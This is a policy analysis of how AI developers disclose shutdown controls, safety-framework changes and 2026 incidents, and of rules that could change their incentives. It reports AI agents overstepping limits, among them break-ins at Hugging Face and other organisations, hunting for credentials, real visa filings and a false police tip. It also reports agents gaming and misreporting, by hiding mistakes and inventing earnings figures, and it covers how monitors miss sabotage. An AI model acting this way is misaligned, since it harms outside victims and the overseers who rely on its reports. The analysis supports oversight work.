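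Guidelight graded only public evidence, so a 0 could mean that a company has no plan or that it has not published one. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, concluded that a company without a public plan is "winging it". The scores alone do not support that, since Anthropic got its 0 two months after it cut off every user of two models within hours.

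Legal caution may explain some of the silence. ZURB reports a lawyer's warning that a company may face a deceptive marketing claim if it makes a specific promise and breaks it. This risk is greatest for companies that doubt they could keep the promise, so a developer with a well-rehearsed plan has less reason to stay silent than one with a poor plan. A company can also avoid the risk by describing what it has already done, as OpenAI did, instead of promising what it will do.

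### What developers told a survey

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, draws on a company questionnaire as well as published documents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the questionnaire. In one question, companies indicated which of five elements of an emergency response they had in place. Z.ai ticked all five, while OpenAI answered in its own words.

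| Element in the questionnaire | Z.ai | OpenAI's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Has a rapid rollback and used it in 2025 |
| Restrict a capability such as web browsing worldwide, tested in the past year | Yes | Has the ability, no mention of a test |
| A full live drill in the past year | Yes | No mention |
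| A written plan with a trigger, a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster | Yes | Formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff |
| 24-hour contact arrangements with government agencies | Yes | No mention |

OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, too flattering. Users could already see the fault, so OpenAI revealed little by admitting the rollback. The episode shows that rollback works for a model serving customers, but not that OpenAI could stop agents running inside its own network.

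Anthropic answered by pointing to its published safety documents. The index shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta, though both answered other parts of the questionnaire. Both must know whether they have held a drill in the past year, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the missing answers. They may have had legal or practical reasons for leaving the question blank, but a company that had done everything on the list could easily have answered "yes".

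Z.ai's answers are the opposite of what its reputation suggests. It has no published safety framework and received a D− overall, while the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) had already recorded four of the five elements from an earlier survey, and noted that Z.ai had disclosed no formal plan. If the answers are true, Z.ai is a clear example of a company that has controls and doesn't show them. But ticking a box is easy, and outsiders cannot check the answers.

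Z.ai also told the institute that it had an internal plan for keeping more advanced AI controllable. It said it had not published the plan because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain. It did not mention security or the risk of alarming anyone.

### Who can order a halt

The published frameworks are often vague about who has authority to stop a model. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body within Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. At OpenAI, leadership can override the internal safety advisory group. Reviewers for the institute's index criticised Meta's framework for giving the board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's for naming no decision-maker.

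These gaps matter because, in Perez's collection of incidents, AI systems often went unstopped when nobody had clear authority to intervene. They are also among the easiest to fix, since appointing someone to make the decision takes no new technology. Publishing that person's job title would give an attacker almost no help, so a company that has appointed someone has little reason to keep it secret. Silence about who decides is therefore better evidence that nobody has been appointed than silence about how a monitor works is evidence that there is no monitor.

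### Automatic shutdown and monitoring

OpenAI has described the most specific plans for stopping its own agents. Axios reports that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would replace the 30 minutes staff currently have to identify a false alarm. An agent taking one action per second would take 1,800 actions in that time. An automatic shutdown would be faster, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work, which may be why OpenAI intends it only for severe issues.

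Anthropic has focused more on detecting sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes automated monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert staff. Anthropic tested the monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight. METR later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

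By publishing those results, Anthropic admitted a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. It could report the results of shutdown drills the same way.

OpenAI overhauled its procedures only after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, its models had been loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. The timing is consistent with the signalling model, because once everybody knew that OpenAI's agents could escape, showing shutdown controls could hardly make them look more dangerous. But OpenAI also had other reasons to act, since it had just learned that it needed better controls, and customers and lawmakers were demanding them.

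Anthropic's experience fits the signalling model less well. It disclosed its own models' intrusions in July, so it too had little left to hide about the danger, yet Guidelight gave it a 0 for its containment plan in August. Anthropic may not have had enough time to write and publish a plan in those few weeks.

### Pledges to pause

A pledge to pause is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if it becomes too dangerous. It is meant to prevent the kind of emergency that a shutdown control ends. In 2025, nine of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had them for halting development.

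The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. One reviewer for the institute's index thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to rivals.

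Developers have a reasonable case for making a pause conditional on what rivals do. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, a company that stops alone may lose customers and influence while barely reducing the danger. Anthropic therefore considers how much risk its models add to the risk that other companies' models already pose. But every company can make the same argument, and two developers that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their promises without ever pausing.

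In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the proposals depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that each could verify. The proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause, and no company had committed to pausing first at that point.

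Companies that talk openly about pausing are worried about falling behind, and evidently not about alarming people with the word. A company that pauses loses sales and perhaps its technical lead, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Outsiders can hold a developer to a published commitment only if they notice when it changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's explanation of its changes. He traced 710 individual commitments across twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the threshold for acting, who had to act, or how strongly the company was bound.

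Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64% of material changes, they would not. In about half of those cases, the company had mentioned the general kind of commitment involved. In the other half, which made up 30% of all material changes, it had not mentioned even that.

| Revision | Material changes | Reader could not identify the change and its direction | No mention of even the general kind of commitment | Share of altered commitments that were weaker, gone or moved elsewhere |
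|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |

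The last column leaves out new commitments, which made up most of the changes in Meta's revision. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanations.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Readers could not identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one, and the share was higher for weakening changes in seven of the eight revisions. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research, but it removed the number and kept only the phrase "substantially accelerating". Its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

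Zhu does not conclude that companies hid these changes on purpose. The people who write the explanations may be more eager to describe the new measures they have worked on. His figures cover all kinds of safety commitments, not just those about pausing or shutting down. They also depend on judgements made largely by language models, which no person other than Zhu independently checked. Other models broadly agreed with him about which changes were material and which way they went, but agreed less about whether a company had fully announced a change or only hinted at it.

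Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 is the most relevant to pausing. The company explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but it did not identify less prominent changes, such as dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Outsiders were likely to notice the end of a pledge to pause, and silence about it would have looked bad, whereas few would have noticed that the commitment to keep a list was gone.

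Anthropic does better than any other company at publishing redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. It has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, one of the documents it cited when the Future of Life Institute asked about emergency response. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes to that framework but cannot check it against the old text.

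### Alarm, secrecy and cost

Fear of alarming people explains little of this record. Developers interrupt users with warnings, publish the failure rates of their monitors and discuss pausing the industry. In its latest framework, Meta promises to publish a description of how its models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down. Fear may still discourage a company from advertising a shutdown control for agents that ignore instructions, but companies that openly discuss worse dangers would risk little by mentioning such a control.

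Security concerns do not explain why companies publish so little about their drills. They also do not justify leaving changes to a public framework unexplained, because an attacker can download both versions and compare them. Busy customers and officials who rely on the company's summary are the most likely to miss the changes.

Cost is a better explanation, because developers are most forthcoming about the controls that cost them least. A stop button takes little engineering, and most of the agents in the index have one. Halting a single agent on a business platform takes more work, and some platforms cannot do it. A rehearsed response team on call day and night costs still more, and only Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had everything on the list. A company that pauses could lose its position in the market, and the leading developers have backed away from promising to pause.

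The same pattern would appear if developers neglected harm to outsiders. A stop button directly benefits paying customers by saving them from a mistaken purchase or a deleted file. Everyone benefits if a developer halts a dangerous model, but few of those people pay the developer for it. It is therefore hard to tell whether cost or neglect of outsiders explains the pattern, and the two probably reinforce each other.

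Both explanations imply that some controls do not exist, and some testimony supports this. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports the view of the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They were speaking of safeguards in general and did not establish which companies lack which controls. Still, their claim concerns what companies have built, which a survey of published documents cannot show.

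Developers' safety frameworks give similar evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management and found their measures against losing control of a model "vastly underdeveloped". A company could have better measures than its framework describes. But developers use these frameworks to persuade regulators and customers that they are careful, so they would have good reason to at least outline a strong control if they had one.

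## What AI developers disclose about incidents and safety tests

Staufer and colleagues found a documented stop mechanism for most of the 30 AI agents in their index, but for 25 of them they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests.

Only nine of the 30 agents had published capability scores, which measure how well an agent does its job. Many developers therefore leave out even results that might help them sell the product, so fear of revealing bad results cannot fully explain why they disclose so little about safety. Some may do little testing, and others may think customers would rather try an agent than read about it.

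AI developers still publish less about safety than about any other subject. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 56% of the safety entries in their index, compared with about 8% of the other entries.

Some agent makers may leave safety testing to the developer of the model they use. The index counted only information about the agent itself. A model that behaves well in conversation may cause trouble once it can run code or spend money, so the developer's results don't fully replace tests of the agent. As in Dye's model, a small agent maker also loses little by staying silent, because outsiders cannot tell whether it has run any safety tests.

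Frontier developers publish more, and some of it is unflattering. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a risk assessment that Anthropic released in February. Anthropic found that two of its models gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons development and other serious crimes in some tests. It also found that one of them, Opus 4.6, was more prone than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a single narrow goal. Anthropic judged the overall risk low but not negligible. It had no obvious need to publish a comparison that made its newest model look worse than its predecessors.

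### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of a scorecard run from Stanford University, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

Part of the fall in 2025 came from new questions in the index and from companies scored for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the scores do not show the steady progress towards full disclosure that unraveling would produce. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little benefit in a high one.

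*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had publicly shown that they were keeping eight promises they made to the US government, starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The study covers one point in time, so it cannot show whether companies were improving.

The companies did worst on their promise to protect their model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers gave credit only for what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights.

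### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, developers had to decide whether to publish what their models had done to other people's computers, as well as test results describing what a model might do. The dates below come mainly from the companies' own reports and from *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents by two Georgetown University researchers.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester detected it | When it became public | Who published first |
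|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 10–12 July | OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on 21 July |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Claude and GPT models took unsanctioned actions in a British government test | 25–28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
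| A Claude model broke into a fourth organisation's system | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models misbehaved in six other cases | From October 2025 | About six weeks later in one case | 16 September | OpenAI |
| A Claude model filed 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| A Claude model sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic |

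The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* mentions that one of Meta's models hacked a real company during a safety test.

The incidents with Claude and the visa forms happened during tests in which the models were supposed to work on exercises. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model that filed the visa applications was meant to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model submitted real applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

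The six safety incidents OpenAI disclosed mostly took place inside the company. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites, and exchanged messages between training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. One model made up earnings figures after failing to find the real ones.

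### Whether the incidents would have come out anyway

OpenAI's admission that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach is weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, without knowing whose model was responsible, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI deserves some credit for speed, since it admitted responsibility the day after connecting the breach to its model.

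Anthropic's July report is better evidence against the prediction that developers hide bad news. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. On 27 July it contacted, or tried to contact, its testing partner and the three victims, and it published its account three days later. By then it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in before being told. A company that wanted to conceal such incidents could have chosen not to look for them, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts firms will do to avoid having to disclose bad results.

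But Anthropic, which had run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, began its review only on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its own incidents. By going second, Anthropic may also have attracted less criticism, much as carmakers lose less market value when they announce a recall soon after a competitor. It praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed several ways in which its own incidents compared favourably, including that it had found the intrusions itself and that its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real.

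The series of disclosures after July also fits Dye's explanation of silence. Before the Hugging Face breach, few people had reason to think that a developer's test agents had attacked anyone. Afterwards, people could reasonably suspect that other developers had similar incidents in their records, which put pressure on those developers to speak up. Anthropic added to the pressure by urging other developers to search their records.

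The six cases OpenAI reported in September are the hardest to explain as a response to imminent exposure, because outsiders could have seen little of what happened. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. He hoped its reports would inform future standards and regulations. That hope is compatible with self-interest, since a company that sets the first standard may influence later compulsory standards. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny when it reported the cases, the earliest of which was 11 months old.

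Anthropic's October disclosures were probably voluntary in the same sense. The police and the State Department had evidence in their files but were unlikely to find it. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the records of a website for unsolved murders, which had marked it as spam.

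OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents that outsiders had not discovered, which shows that developers do not hide everything they can. But nearly all of these reports followed one breach that the companies could not have kept out of the news, so they are weak evidence of what developers do when nobody is paying attention.

### Slow to detect, quick to publish

Hoefer distinguishes between when an incident happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told anyone. In 2026, most of the delay between incidents and their disclosure came before the developer knew about them.

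| Event | Time before the developer knew | Time from then until the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 8 to 10 days | 1 day |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three July cases | At least 12 weeks | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | At least 6 months | 9 to 39 days |
| False police tip | About 10 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's discarded training in February | None | At least 6 months |

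The last row is the exception. Anthropic knew about that problem from the start but published nothing until 31 August. That case had no outside victim, and a developer might well disclose faster when it owes an explanation to someone it has harmed.

Timing could also explain why some disclosures were faster. Every quick disclosure in the table came after the Hugging Face breach, when silence had become riskier, whereas Anthropic made its decision about the discarded training in February. One slow case is not enough to separate the effect of having a victim from the effect of public attention.

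It is also debatable when to start counting. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed problematic behaviour by the agents in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but that nobody responded adequately. OpenAI did not know then that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but a better-organised company would have followed up on the warning. This was therefore more a failure of incident-response capacity than of disclosure.

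Victims can also be slow to recognize an attack. Hugging Face's security software linked the first signs of the attack but did not rate them serious enough to page the on-call staff. Neither developers nor outsiders can count on someone outside the company to discover a developer's incidents.

OpenAI has now set deadlines for publishing cases. Any employee may report a suspected case, which the company's safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will usually involve other organisations, follow a slower schedule, although the company may issue an early notice.

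The slower track has a reasonable purpose, because a victim may need time to fix a weakness before it becomes public. But the incidents that most interest outsiders may then take the longest to appear. Publishing deadlines also don't shorten the months before anyone at the company notices the problem. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays with leaders of the company that the disclosure would embarrass.

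### Later searches found earlier incidents

Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In July, the company said that its earliest incidents dated to April. In August, while gathering material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents, it found a batch of records that its search had missed. SecurityWeek reports that these records revealed the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then said that it had found no further cases of comparable or greater severity. This did not rule out less severe cases, and in October the company reported the visa applications and the police tip.

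Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. By September, Lemieux and Abouzeid note, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. Anthropic volunteered serious facts in its July report, but it interpreted them more favourably to its models than it did later.

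OpenAI's incident record has grown in a similar way. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, searched public records of web activity and found that AI agents doing ordinary research tasks had probed websites for weaknesses. Three unsuccessful attempts took place in May and June, and Transluce linked two of them to the agents involved in the Hugging Face affair. It found the same pattern as early as March, and possibly in November 2025. OpenAI has said its review of its agents' activity logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties.

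These later discoveries show that a developer's first account of an incident can leave out a good deal, even if it is honest. They do not show that either company lied. Anthropic found and published its own omission, and OpenAI may not have known what Transluce would find.

### Why nobody can count the undisclosed cases

The public learns about an incident only if it is detected and published. Suppose two developers each publish ten incidents in a year. The first had 20 incidents, detected all of them and hid half. The second had 100, detected ten and published all ten. Their public counts are identical, so readers can't tell from them which developer had fewer incidents, which missed most of its incidents, or which hid some.

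Partial monitoring produces a particular kind of gap. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Suppose the monitors caught everything in the samples they covered. Misbehaviour that occurred in only one sample would have had a 20% chance of being in view. For misbehaviour that occurred in 20 samples, the chance that the monitors saw at least one would be

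1 − 0.8^20 = 0.99.

Monitoring a fifth of a model's activity works well for finding behavior that the model repeats often, but it is likely to miss a single serious act.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate an unknown total by comparing two separate searches. If a developer lists 12 incidents, an outside group lists 10, and 4 appear on both lists, the developer seems to have found 40% of all incidents, which implies a total of about 30. The method works only if the searches are independent and either search could have found every incident. AI incidents don't meet the second condition, because an outside group cannot find an incident that left no trace beyond the developer's network.

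Amir and his co-authors could study undisclosed cyberattacks because outsiders eventually exposed some of them. AI researchers have few such cases so far, and they could not tell from exposed cases how many others remained hidden. OpenAI warns readers not to treat its reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave.

The UK AI Security Institute's report is unusual because it includes tests in which nothing went wrong. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 tests between 25 and 28 July and found unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions across 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two across 35. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so these rates do not apply to products on sale. But outsiders can use them to compare the two models, which they cannot do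 when each developer chooses which incidents to report.

Counting published incidents can also make the most candid companies look the most dangerous. If simulations and academic experiments are excluded, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers named in Lemieux and Abouzeid's list of incidents. The two companies may have had more incidents than their rivals, or they may have looked harder, published more, or attracted more attention from researchers. A customer who avoided both because of that list might choose a developer that had never searched its records for incidents.

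### What disclosure cost

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed the false tip, the authorities publicly criticised the company for taking two months to do so. Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time. The criticism is fair if it concerns the company's monitoring, but a developer could conclude that Anthropic would have had less trouble if it had said nothing about a message that the police website had already discarded as spam.

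In response to Anthropic's October report, the White House's new task force on advanced AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Anthropic had already briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office did so after judging the documents the companies had provided voluntarily to be insufficient.

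*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. An investigation could end in a fine, but its legal basis is uncertain because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

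Developers would draw different lessons from these investigations. Anthropic might have avoided attention by keeping quiet, but OpenAI could not have, because Hugging Face would have been a public victim whatever OpenAI did. If the Commission treats the two companies alike, other developers may decide that searching old records for unnoticed break-ins is a mistake. If it takes no action against either, they may decide that breaking into other organisations' systems during a test has no legal consequences.

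Disclosing incidents also exposes developers to legal risk. Hoefer notes that a frank incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent a repeat. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing less detail, but this makes the report less useful to other developers.

The harm a developer suffers from disclosing an incident is hard to separate from the harm it suffers from the incident itself. For example, regulators have reason to investigate a break-in however they hear of it. Disclosure adds the most harm to the developer when nobody else would have found out about the incident, which is also when the public most depends on the developer to report it.

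### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic had a different reason to disclose risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company going public in the United States must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. This encourages companies to list every risk they can think of.

Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's earlier filing had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic's warnings ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's IPO.

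*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems with less human oversight might take harmful actions on a large scale. It added that a serious incident at any frontier developer could affect its business, even if its own models were not involved.

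The warnings these journalists quoted are about what might happen. They include no control failure that Anthropic had not already reported, though the filing is long and may include details the press left out. The company's voluntary reports are much more specific, identifying the models involved, when they acted and, in some cases, how they reasoned. Its July report on three break-ins gives more information about how well Anthropic controls its agents than a general warning that AI might act without human intervention.

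Warning about human extinction may also harm a developer less than admitting a failure in its own monitoring. Every frontier developer could print the same warning, so it gives investors no reason to prefer one company's shares to another's. An admission that a company took ten weeks to notice a false police tip applies only to that company.

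## Rules that would change the incentives

Securities law gave Anthropic a reason to warn investors about human extinction, but at the end of November 2026, no US federal law clearly required an AI developer to report that its agents had broken into someone else's computers. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two delayed disclosures. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

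A reporting duty could have forced both companies to disclose sooner. It would not make a developer build a shutdown control, or show outsiders that an existing control works, so those failures need other remedies.

### Requiring everyone to have a shutdown control

A law that requires every developer to install a shutdown control removes any stigma of having one, because the control is no longer a sign that a particular developer expects trouble. The law would also help if the reason developers leave controls out is that other people bear the harm.

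The closest federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power. The bill covers the power to shut a model down, and it also tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers back to an earlier version. A developer may hesitate to switch off a model that a hospital or power company relies on, so it is more likely to use a control that does less damage.

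Congress had not passed the bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed after the November elections and before the next Congress began.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it. The bill does give the decision to the Secretary, who could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

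The bill is much vaguer about what would justify an order. The Secretary could act whenever an AI system had hidden a capability from a monitor or pursued a goal its developer did not intend, even if the system had done little harm. The response would have to be proportionate, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about what was proportionate in June, when Anthropic withdrew two models after an order over what it considered a minor flaw.

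A bigger weakness is that the bill doesn't require developers to rehearse a shutdown. The Secretary could investigate a company without first ordering it to act, but an audit would be mandatory only after such an order. A developer might therefore not discover that its control is faulty until an emergency.

The bill would also miss a dangerous model from a company with little revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, has a similar limit. Its own findings state that smaller developers' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

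The EU's AI Act also requires that people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The requirement did not yet apply in December 2026. It covers particular uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, so it would do little about a research agent on a developer's own network.

California nearly imposed a broader duty in 2024 with SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 requires published safety frameworks and incident reports but no shutdown control.

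OpenAI opposed SB 1047. But in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it wanted California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). This fits the signalling model, which predicts that developers will welcome a rule that binds all of them. But OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible after the break-in, or to burden smaller competitors.

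### Drills that outsiders can believe

Developers could respond to a law requiring shutdown controls by installing ones that don't work, much as cigarette makers once sold filters that let the tar through. An unannounced, timed drill would show whether a control works, especially if an auditor checked afterward that no AI agent still had working passwords.

A believable drill would also change what a developer gains by installing the control. In the earlier illustration, a working control prevents four accidents in five. If customers think there is only a 40% chance that a developer's control works, they expect it to remove 32% of the risk, and no high-risk developer gains by showing one. If a successful drill raises their confidence to 90%, they expect it to remove 72% of the risk, and about 87% of high-risk developers install the control.

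In October 2026, the US federal standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which advises developers to rehearse their response to incidents, build ways to terminate agents rapidly and work with independent auditors. The guidance is voluntary, so the developers with the worst controls can ignore it. Fischer and Presta note that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits.

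Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The value of those audits will depend on how much the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much they can see.

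| Level | Length of audit | What auditors can examine | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, with limited internal information | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| 2 | Months at least | Logs, safety documents, past incidents and staff from several teams | Expected by the middle of 2026 |
| 3 | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
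| 4 | Continuous | Systems, hardware and management, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend first-level audits for frontier AI in general and second-level audits as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A first-level audit could confirm that a developer can withdraw its chatbot, which Anthropic already demonstrated in June. A shutdown drill on the agents inside the company would probably need a second-level audit.

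Audits at either level may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. A developer cannot easily fake an agent's shutdown, but it could leave some agents off the list it gives the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may examine the best-behaved product while a riskier internal system goes unchecked, and that a software change can make a finding outdated within days.

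The main practical objection is that few organisations can do these audits, and the audited company usually pays for them. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors seem to have nudged scores up to an A even though the restaurants did not employ them. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has more reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Timing a shutdown also leaves less room for leniency than judging a company's safety in general.

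### Forms that leave no blanks

The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their emergency arrangements, but outsiders could not interpret the gaps in the published answers. A law requiring developers to complete a standard form would fix that. The form could require each developer to state when it last halted all its internal agents in a drill, how long this took, and which job title has the authority to order such a halt. A developer could lawfully answer "never" but could not leave an answer blank.

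Such a form would work because a developer cannot plausibly claim not to know whether it has held a drill.

California's SB 53, the closest law in force, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, but gives them considerable freedom over what it contains. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. According to the paper, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

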